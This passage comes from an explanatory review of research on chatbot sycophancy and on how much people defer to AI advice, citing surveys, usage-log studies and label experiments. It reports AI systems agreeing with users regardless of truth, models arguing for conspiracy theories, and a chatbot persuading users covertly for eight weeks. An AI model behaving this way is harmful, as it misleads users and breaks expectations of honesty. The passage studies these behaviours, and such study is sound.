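The next simulation used an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. She did far better, and if the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed and her belief stayed near 50%, though she learned little about vaccines. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. She was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made them up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

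The remaining risk for informed users is small in absolute terms. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* notes that the chart for informed users only goes up to 1.5%, while the chart for trusting users goes up to 60%. Probability theory also implies that someone who starts out 50% sure of a claim and has correct assumptions about a source will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The "ideal" user who spirals half the time calculates perfectly, but from a false assumption that accounts for most of the danger in the model. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

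Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, added a second person, who talks to the user afterwards and assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. Informed users almost never became deluded, but their effect on the listener was still 85% to 95% as large as that of trusting users. Much of the harm that informed users pass on may be ignorance rather than false belief, because Konigsberg measures the effect against what the listener would have believed if the chatbot had been impartial, and both people would have learned the truth from an impartial chatbot.

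### What the models assume

All of these models assume a belief about the source and derive its consequences. They show that someone who takes an agreeable chatbot for an impartial one will become overconfident, even without wishful thinking or laziness. They can't show that real users hold that belief, which would take surveys. Batista and Griffiths' experiment doesn't show this either, because they measured discovery and confidence, not what participants thought about how the AI chose its sequences. In Wason's original puzzle, people made the same kind of error with no AI involved, by testing only numbers that fitted their own guesses.

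Real cases may also work differently from the model. Chandra and colleagues note that both Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot for 100 rounds. In a later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), whether a delusion takes hold also depends on how much the user likes flattery and how genuine their sources are.

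*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites a study of radiologists reading X-rays with AI predictions. A Bayesian model fitted the radiologists' judgments better than several alternatives once it included the assumption that they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. But people may also discount AI heavily. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and estimated that they gave its information only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. The data could not show clearly whether these people also ignored the overlap.

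Discounting offsets some of the overconfidence. If the user in the first example applied the same discount to the imagined ratio of 9, one yes would raise their confidence to about 65% and three would raise it to about 87%. Both are still well above the justified 53% and 58%. On a question where the model is reliable, the same discount would make the user too hesitant.

### Protection for a user who knows the source is agreeable

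Knowing that a chatbot tends to agree helps only if the user adjusts the likelihood ratio, which requires some idea of how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. One way to find out is to ask from both sides in separate conversations. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend could describe the quarrel again as the friend would. If the chatbot takes the narrator's side both times, the two answers cancel and the user should stay at 50%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats support for both parties to one conflict as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the judgments are inconsistent.

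If the chatbot supports the user in the first conversation and still does so when the friend appears to be asking, the second answer is much stronger evidence than the first because it disagrees with the person who appears to be asking. With the rates in the example, and if the two answers are independent, the user can raise their confidence that they are right from 50% to about 77%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second answer.

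Keeping one's own opinion out of the question also helps, although wording is an unreliable safeguard. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy increased as users went from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. For *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices such as a cat's name. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 points on average. But sounding unsure didn't make the models neutral, since nearly all of them agreed more often with a suggestion ending in "maybe?" than with one ending in "right?".

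Neutral wording can't supply facts that the user left out. For those, the user needs a source that doesn't depend on their account, such as the original messages or someone else who was there. When looking for a pattern, they can ask for a broad set of cases before mentioning a theory, which comes close to the random sequences that worked best in Batista and Griffiths' experiment. Asking the same chatbot again provides neither an independent source nor a broad set of cases.

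## What surveys and usage records show about perceived objectivity

Most Americans polled say they don't trust AI to be unbiased. Yet records of real conversations contain many requests for a chatbot's verdict on the user's own life.

### How many people trust AI to be unbiased

In 2025 the polling firm Gallup asked US adults whether they trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Only 2% trusted it fully, and 29% somewhat. The nonprofit Candid reports that 40% in the same survey distrusted it somewhat and 20% fully. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions", and 8% answered a great deal and 24% a fair amount. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that asked voters about information on politics and current events instead of decisions.

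| Who answered | What they would trust AI to do | Trust it | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2025 | Make fair and unbiased decisions | 31% | 60% |
| US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |
| US voters, June 2026 | Provide accurate and unbiased information | at most 43% | 57% |

Low trust in AI hasn't stopped people from using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four US adults uses a chatbot every day, although more adults expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults, found that use of AI had risen significantly in a year while trust had barely changed. Within the 2025 survey, though, people who used AI were twice as likely to trust it as people who didn't. Using AI may make people trust it, or people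 who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

The wording of these questions limits what the answers mean. Someone who thinks AI is impartial but often wrong has no good answer to a question about "accurate and unbiased" information. "AI" also covers software that screens job applicants or recognises faces. A person could not trust a machine to decide who gets a loan and still think, as Connor Frame did, that ChatGPT is neutral when giving advice about a quarrel with friends.

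Two YouGov results on ethics show how much the wording can matter. In the spring poll, 23% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it little or not at all. In July, YouGov reported that 11% trusted AI to make such decisions and 73% didn't. Trust is unlikely to have halved in under four months. The spring poll offered four degrees of trust, while the July figures only divide people into those who trust AI and those who don't. That probably explains more of the difference than any change of opinion.

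### Compared with whom

None of these questions mentions a human alternative. Suppose someone rates AI 4 out of 10 for impartiality and their relatives 2 out of 10. They would probably tell a pollster that they don't trust AI to be unbiased, but they would still have a reason to prefer its verdict on a family argument. The machine heuristic compares machines with people in this way, so low trust in AI doesn't rule it out.

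YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026) asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with people on ability. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. Heavy users rated AI more highly on all three. These answers show that many Americans think AI knows more than people do, but not that they think it is fairer, since someone can be well informed and still biased.

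Most evidence that people expect machines to be more objective than humans comes from academic research. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including a 2022 study by Shivani Kapania and colleagues of why people in India grant authority to AI. Its title begins "Because AI is 100% right and safe". The study came out months before ChatGPT, so it is evidence about attitudes to earlier systems. It also suggests that American scepticism may not be typical of other countries.

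Researchers can measure the machine heuristic directly with a scale that Yang and Sundar published in 2024. Its questions are about machines in general, so it separates people's beliefs about machines from their opinion of a particular chatbot. These can differ, as when someone believes that machines are generally impartial but makes an exception for one company's model because of its owner's politics.

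Another weakness of scales that ask about a particular model is that a rating of one quality may mostly reflect general approval of the model. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 users in the UK to rate the language model they used most on eight qualities, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The eight ratings rose and fell together closely enough for the researchers to treat them as one score. A researcher can still look at the fairness rating alone, but it may have this weakness, as may the ratings that Stray and colleagues collected.

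### Asking a chatbot to judge

Usage records avoid the problem of survey wording because they contain what people typed outside a survey. Cheng and colleagues used them to study how often people treat a language model as an oracle, meaning an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. They sorted requests by how much of the judgment the user handed to the model. For each of four tasks, they described one role in which the model supplies the answer and another in which it helps the user reach one. The examples here apply their categories to a quarrel with a friend.

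| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What could this message mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was it rude to cancel?" | Deliberator: "How do people see late cancellations?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I apologise?" | Strategist: "What are my options now?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology." | Editor: "Make my apology shorter." |

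A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to none. Two people independently sorted a sample of 219 messages, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model agreed with the two people about as well (0.71 and 0.65) as they agreed with each other (0.67). This level of agreement is reasonable for such a subjective task, but many classifications remain doubtful.

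The researchers first applied the method to two public collections. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release. The researchers took 60,376 messages from it that had some personal or subjective content and were written between February 2023 and May 2024. They took another 8,526 messages from ThoughtTrace, written by 1,058 people in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat messages and 38% of the ThoughtTrace messages fitted any of the eight roles. The rest included factual questions, creative writing and descriptions of people's own situations.

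When people did want help understanding someone or judging right and wrong, they asked the model for the answer in more than 90% of requests in both collections. They asked it to decide in about 45% of requests about what to do, and to produce the text in just over half of requests about writing.

The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks because people normally ask questions like "Was it rude to cancel?" They ask their friends the same thing without intending to adopt whatever the friend says, and few would ask anyone for a range of perspectives instead. To find out whether people defer more to a machine, researchers need to know how the same people would put the question to a human. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 520 people.

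### The trend since 2023

In WildChat, requests for interpretations and verdicts made up a growing share of the messages that fitted a role, while requests for a range of options declined. But when the researchers counted all messages, only the growth in requests for interpretations was statistically significant. ThoughtTrace covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

The longer record comes from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, a total of 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues divided the messages into three-month periods and found that the share of oracle requests rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation measures how steadily the share rose but not by how much, since a rise from 20% to 22% in equal steps would have a correlation of 1.

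The results by subject give a better idea of the size of the change. Over the two years to August 2026, the odds that a message asked for a verdict rose by 49% a year in conversations about work and learning, and by 31% a year in conversations about relationships. Requests for a decision also became more common in conversations about work and learning, but the change in those about relationships was small and not significant. Donors asked the model to write for them less often in both areas, so they weren't handing over more of every kind of task. The growth in requests for verdicts on relationships is the closest match to Frame's question about his friends.

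Some of the trend may come from changes in who contributed messages. A donor who opened an account in 2025 appears only in the later periods, and if people who started later ask for more verdicts, the average rises even if no one's habits change. The chatbots also changed over these years. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations from a change in users' behaviour.

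The donors are also an unusual group. Of 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 met the conditions, which included regular use of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and more than 50 past conversations. Only 52 of them uploaded their data and finished the study. Their histories can show how some committed users behave, but not how common that behaviour is among the public.

### What users remember of their own use

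Before uploading anything, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, slightly better than the six or seven expected from random guessing among eight roles.

The donors' mistakes mostly understated their use of the AI as an oracle. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to make a decision fourth, but it was the most common use in their messages. They ranked asking it to lay out the considerations second, but it was the second least common. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for non-oracle roles.

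Some of this gap may exist because users and the classifier categorize the same message differently. The questionnaire listed both "Judge whether something is right, wrong, or appropriate" and "Help me get more information to make a judgment" as uses. Someone who types "Was it rude to cancel?" and treats the reply as one opinion among several could honestly choose the second, while a classifier that sees only the message would choose the first. The questionnaire also covered only six months, while some histories went back years.

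After seeing charts of their own messages with examples, 51 of the 52 donors accepted the classifier's analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote about asking the AI what to think or do, "I knew I used it a lot, but not ..." Nineteen said they intended to do this less, but 25 thought they used AI about the right amount and 23 thought they used it too much. The charts may have influenced these reactions, since they contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and the first sounds unflattering.

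If regular users misjudge how often they ask a chatbot to decide for them, their poll answers about trust may be an equally poor guide to what they do. But the requests for verdicts don't show that the 73% of Americans who don't trust AI with ethical decisions are contradicting themselves. The poll and the messages come from different people, and someone can ask for a verdict without trusting it.

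### How often users question an answer

A user's next message gives some indication of how they took an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 answers from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several chatbots had shared publicly. They counted 368,644 cases in which the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user's next message engaged with it. A language model then sorted the user's message into one of three types:

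- Checking: the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering a different answer.
- Challenging: the user disputes the answer, points out an error or proposes a correction.
- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.

Suppose a chatbot says that a museum opens at nine. A user who replies "Are you sure?" is checking the answer, one who replies "The website says ten" is challenging it, and one who replies "How do I get there?" is accepting it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest. They challenged somewhat more often than they checked. Right after accepting one answer, users challenged the next 10.1% of the time and checked it 8.2% of the time.

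The rate of checking and challenging varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, it was above 70% in the most sceptical tenth. Conversations that began with a technical problem were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%). A likely reason is that users can often see when technical advice has failed. If a program still crashes after they have followed the chatbot's instructions, they don't need to be sceptical to say so. A user who asks whether they were rude to a friend gets no such clear sign that the answer is wrong.

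Biswas and Lin also looked for features that might make an answer seem well founded. A word search found that about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but a hand check of about 20 answers suggests that the true share was nearer 21%. Only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, though the true share could be higher because the saved conversations may lack some links that users saw.

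Users questioned answers containing phrases such as "research suggests" slightly more often than other answers, after the researchers controlled for topic, model and answer length. Such phrases make an answer sound as if it rests on something outside the model. The result is weak evidence either way on whether they make users more deferential, because chatbots may mention research mainly on subjects where people already disagree. All the measured features of an answer together predicted the user's reaction only a little better than chance.

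It is tempting to read 28.7% as a sign that people defer to chatbots about 70% of the time, but the figure can't support that:

- Someone who opens another tab, confirms the answer and returns with a new question counts as accepting it.
- Someone who disbelieves the answer and closes the window doesn't appear at all, because the study needs a next message. Neither does someone who believes it and leaves.
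- The researchers didn't know which answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether users questioned wrong answers more often than right ones. Accepting 70% of answers would be overcautious if 95% were correct and reckless if half were.
- When a person reviewed samples of the model's sorting, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels were correct, but only 81% of the "accepting" ones. Some of the replies that counted as acceptance may really have been questions or objections.

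### Why people ask

A record of Frame's question would not show whether he asked ChatGPT because it seemed objective or because it was midnight and his mother was asleep. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked their donors why they turned to AI with personal questions. The most common reasons were practical: it was available when they needed it (81%), and it was faster or easier than asking a person (65%). A smaller majority, 58%, said that it felt less judgmental than a person.

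That last reason is distinct from perceived objectivity, though the two are easy to confuse. A "judgmental" friend disapproves of people, and a chatbot that never disapproves may be pleasant to confide in without being impartial. A user could value it because it takes their side. The donors also mentioned benefits that don't suggest deference, such as new perspectives (83%) and a clearer understanding of the situation (77%). Their account of why they asked also deserves some caution, because they remembered poorly what they had asked.

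Comparing attitudes and behaviour across groups can't settle the question either. American adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to trust AI with ethical decisions, though only 22% of them do. In ThoughtTrace, people under 34 made more oracle requests than older people. Trust may lead younger people to defer more, but they may also have more unsettled questions about work and relationships, or be more comfortable typing to a machine. Even a study that recorded both attitudes and messages for the same people would have this problem. Only an experiment that varied the source labels could show that perceived objectivity causes deference.

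## Experiments comparing advice labelled as human or machine

If people defer to chatbots because they think machines are impartial, they should follow the same advice less when they believe a person wrote it. Experiments test this by labelling an identical message as human or machine and comparing how much it influences people under each label. Researchers assign the labels at random, so on average the groups differ only in what they believe about the source.

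If an argument for a new bus lane raises support by 10 points under an AI label and by 7 under a human one, the label effect is 3 points. The other 7 could come from the argument itself or from deference that people would show to any source. A label effect of zero therefore shows only that people deferred no more to the machine than to the person, and they may have deferred to both. The effect also depends on which person the experimenter chooses, since people may respond differently to a professor than to a stranger.

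### The machine heuristic before chatbots

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic in 2008 as one of several mental shortcuts that features of a technology can trigger. In 2019 Sundar and Kim tested it on 160 people who were making airline reservations with an online agent. People were more likely to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than the others did, but the two groups treated the human agent alike. This is good evidence that the belief affected behaviour. But the participants were deciding whether their card number was safe, not whether a machine judges fairly.

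Two other findings from before ChatGPT seem to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation: people revised their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The findings are compatible if people expect a lot from machines at first but quickly lose confidence once they see mistakes. In both sets of studies the machine mostly supplied a number, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons and answers objections.

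### A chatbot and a scientist on sunscreen

In February 2024, researchers in Germany asked 1,059 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. About half read answers from a chatbot called ChatAI. The rest read the same answers from "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", a scientist who was answering questions online. The answers were correct and ended by recommending the sunscreen. Based on the machine heuristic, the researchers predicted that people would find the chatbot more objective and therefore trust it more.

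Participants rated the scientist as more objective than the chatbot. They also rated the scientist as more trustworthy, with an average of 5.64 out of 7 compared with 5.11 for the chatbot (Cohen's f = 0.31). The information was the same, but its average credibility rating was 5.38 when attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when attributed to the chatbot.

The researchers also varied the format. Some participants watched the chat unfold with typing indicators, while others saw everything at once under structured headings. The researchers expected the static page to seem more objective because it more closely resembled machine output, but participants rated the unfolding chat as more objective, regardless of the source. Few studies have directly tested whether an impersonal layout makes an answer look impartial.

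The choice of human matters a great deal because the title "Prof. Dr." signals expertise as well as humanity. The chatbot was also unfamiliar in early 2024. Connor Frame's alternative to ChatGPT was his mother, and the experiment can't show whether the professor or his mother would have been rated as more objective. Participants also didn't have to act on the advice, so the experiment measured ratings, not deference.

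The researchers then asked whether perceived objectivity explained the scientist's advantage in trust. A mediation analysis splits the effect of the source on trust into a part that runs through objectivity and a part that doesn't:

Total effect = (effect of source on objectivity × link between objectivity and trust) + direct effect

In standardised units, the total effect on trust was 0.25, of which 0.10 was direct. The effect on objectivity was 0.18 and the link between objectivity and trust was 0.85, so the indirect effect through objectivity was about 0.15 (0.18 × 0.85), or roughly 60% of the total. For credibility, almost all of the effect was through objectivity.

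A correlation of 0.85 is so strong that the two scales may barely measure different things. The researchers used the same scales in an earlier experiment on disclaimers, where each scale's common factor explained 69% of the variation in people's answers for objectivity and 65% for trustworthiness. The two scales correlated at 0.84, so they shared about 71% of their variation (0.84 squared). That is more than the items within either scale had in common, and by a common rule of thumb in survey research, such scales don't measure separate qualities. Earlier research did find that laypeople distinguish objectivity from trustworthiness, but a correct answer about sunscreen gives them little reason to rate the two differently.

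Even with distinct scales, the analysis wouldn't establish that perceived objectivity causes trust. Participants were randomly assigned a source, but how objective they found it was not randomized. Those who trusted the professor may have called him objective for that reason, or a good general impression may have raised both ratings. A model with trust as the mediator and objectivity as the outcome would also show a strong indirect effect. To test the causal claim, an experimenter would have to change perceived objectivity directly, for example by telling some participants that the source's employer sells sunscreen, and see whether they still followed the advice.

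### Asking a machine or a person to decide

In a real conversation, people also choose what to ask. Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 520 Americans to test whether people leave more of the judgment to a machine than to a person. Each participant picked a relationship or career decision they were unsure about, said which way they were leaning, and discussed it for six to eight turns.

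Some participants knew they were talking to an AI (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). Others believed they were talking to another participant, but it was one of the same models posing as a person, with delays to make it convincing.

| | Talking to an AI | Talking to a supposed human |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that handed over a judgment | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Participants who sent at least one such message | 65.4% | 51.2% |
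| Participants who sent two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |

Most of the difference came from people asking what they should do, which made up 13.9% of messages to the AI and 8.1% of messages to the supposed human. People clearly don't ask only machines for a verdict, since half of the participants asked someone they took for a stranger.

Participants did not all receive the same messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. A model playing an ordinary person may describe personal experience or say "I don't know", and both would discourage participants from asking it for a decision. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the partner's style may explain part of the gap.

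Talking to a person also differs from talking to a machine in ways unrelated to objectivity. People may feel rude making a stranger responsible for a decision about their marriage. They may also worry about looking helpless, or expect the other person to want to talk about their own problems in return. A chatbot's knowledge is another reason to ask it for more help.

Before the conversation, participants in the AI group had also described AI with a metaphor. A metaphor one standard deviation warmer was associated with 55% higher odds of handing over at least one judgment. This fits poorly with the idea that people defer to AI because it seems cold and impartial, but it doesn't prove that warmth causes the requests. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people see AI as both warm and competent.

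### Whether the label changes minds

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, kept the message the same across source labels. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a short argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told participants that an expert AI model had generated it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its source. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

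The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference wasn't significant (95% confidence interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Judgments of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly either. In the AI group, 94.6% of people believed the label, compared with 89.3% in the human group. When people who didn't believe the label were excluded, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance.

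The title emphasises that labels don't reduce persuasion, but the interval is more informative about the machine heuristic. The data are compatible with a disadvantage of two or three points for the AI label, but hard to reconcile with an advantage of more than about 0.8 points. Calling both sources experts made the comparison fairer than the one between ChatAI and a professor. However, the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade readers whatever the source.

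*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always took the opposite side from the participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded.

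Tomaino's explanation rests on how people argue with an AI rather than on its perceived objectivity. In pilot studies, people thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, either because it couldn't really hold an opinion or because its position was fixed in advance. They therefore saw little point in defending their own view, and not defending it made them more open to the other one. An AI without opinions might seem impartial, whereas one with a programmed position is more like an advocate. If believing that its position is fixed is enough on its own to stop people arguing, they could defer to a machine they consider biased.

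Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes related experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing political message when they thought it came from an AI. They were also more willing to share it and felt less animosity toward the other side. This openness could lead to agreement, though the two are not the same.

Other evidence goes against a machine advantage. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a 554-person study by Ballot and colleagues in which people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. The topic may explain the different result, since people have more reason to defend a conspiracy theory than a preference for morning exercise, and may be more suspicious of who built the machine.

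*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators had equal effects on perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. The effects may differ between situations. For actual behaviour, AI did better than humans in one-way messages such as newscasts but not in live chats, whereas Tomaino's experiments would suggest the reverse.

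A human label sometimes makes people less careful. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments on a 5-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants rated the faulty comments 3.35 on average when they were labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when they were labelled as written by an AI, and 2.40 when they had no label. They rated sound comments about the same under every label. If people assumed that machines reason more objectively, the AI label should have made the faulty comments look considerably better, but their ratings stayed close to those with no label.

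### Assistants that are consistently wrong

A study that uses questions with known answers can also measure misplaced deference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered them all and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser told to defend an assigned answer, and answered those five again.

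In their third experiment the adviser was GPT-4.5. It was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. This was the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

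| The model's record on the first four questions | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people who had just received four wrong answers from the model gave up a correct belief about as often as people who had received four right ones, with no significant difference between the groups. Feedback made people with the bad adviser less likely to give up a correct belief, but it made people with the good adviser more likely to do so, because they had learned to trust the model. That trust was reasonable given the model's record, but it led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer.

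Other participants in the same experiment received only the line "The LLM Assistant says" followed by an answer. The line gave no reasons, so anyone who switched because of it was deferring in the strict sense. In this group, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance, which suggests that some participants did defer to the bare assertion. Because no group received the same line from a person, the experiment doesn't show how much of that deference was due to the source being a machine.

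The fourth experiment did include human advisers. It paired some participants with another participant, whose job was to persuade them, and others with GPT-5. The researchers called both just "an advisor". On the first question where the adviser disagreed, 83% of those paired with GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those paired with a person.

The advisers wrote their own messages, and the model's were about four times as long, so this gap isn't a label effect. Jones and colleagues also found that 94% of the people advised by the model recognised that it was an AI, so their beliefs about the source coincided with longer and probably better-informed arguments.

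The people with human advisers offer a better test, because 53% of them wrongly thought their adviser was an AI. They were persuaded about as often as those who knew it was a person (51% and 47%, a difference well within chance). The comparison included only 123 people, and their beliefs about the adviser weren't randomly assigned. Fluent messages, for instance, might have made people both suspect an AI and find the argument convincing. But that would tend to make supposed AI advisers appear more persuasive, and the results showed no such advantage.

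All participants in this experiment received feedback, and they gave a machine's record more weight than a person's. On the last question, 90% followed a model that had been right four times, compared with 55% for a model that had been right only twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Older studies of algorithms found a similar pattern, in which trust started high and fell sharply after errors. People may expect a machine to be consistent, as an instrument would be, and so treat a few answers as proof of its quality.

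People were also less selective in relying on the model. On the last question, they switched to the model's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap of 15 points. The rates for human advisers were 65% and 33%, a gap of 32 points. The difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that people can more easily tell good arguments from bad ones when a human makes them.

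### Hidden and open persuasion

People who think a chatbot is neutral have no reason to be on guard, so slanted answers might persuade them more when the slant is hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

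Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

So an appearance of neutrality didn't make the hidden arguments powerful. But the groups differed in how much persuasion they received as well as in whether they knew about it. Users who rarely mentioned the policy rarely saw the hidden arguments, while everyone in the open conversation discussed the policy throughout. The experiment realistically estimates how a slanted chatbot might affect political opinions over two months, but it can't show whether the same argument works better when its purpose is hidden. Personal advice also differs, because a user who asks whether they were rude to a friend has raised the topic themselves.

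*Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of openness, in conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made the reduction about 1.8 points smaller than in the standard conversation, with a plausible range from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among those participants. An AI that was not instructed to persuade and simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments did about as well as the standard version. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments had a credibly different effect, so what the AI told people mattered far more than whether it seemed neutral.

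### Lower ratings, similar influence

In several experiments, an AI label lowered people's opinion of a source without making them follow it less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people told that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but their intention to use the advice did not change. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports the same pattern. In the imagined quarrels described earlier, people also trusted a supposed AI less but were no less swayed by it.

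The same survey includes an exception, an experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated, especially when the alternative label was a human expert. Labels also have a stronger effect on images than on text. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

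Pictures and arguments support claims in different ways, which may explain the contrast. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence only if a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the evidence. Learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. A reader who thinks poorly of AI can still find the argument convincing, and accepting it for that reason isn't deference.

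But people also follow machines even when they have noticed that the machines are unreliable. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, participants said that the always-wrong model made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale). Yet on the last question, which they were unsure about, they adopted the always-wrong model's answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the always-right model.

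People can rate a source more highly when it misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against. The Debrief reports another experiment, in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

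People's opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them. A user who tells a pollster that AI is biased may be persuaded by its advice as easily as someone who thinks it is neutral, particularly when they are unsure of the answer and won't find out later whether the advice was right. Both conditions usually hold when someone asks about a quarrel with a friend.

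## Experiments on sycophantic answers

Researchers study sycophancy by having some people talk to a chatbot that takes their side and others to one that doesn't. These experiments vary the message, while the label experiments varied only its supposed author. Comparing the two groups shows whether agreement affects people's judgment. It can also show whether agreement makes a chatbot look impartial, which matters because people like Connor Frame go to ChatGPT for a neutral opinion.

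### How often models take the user's side

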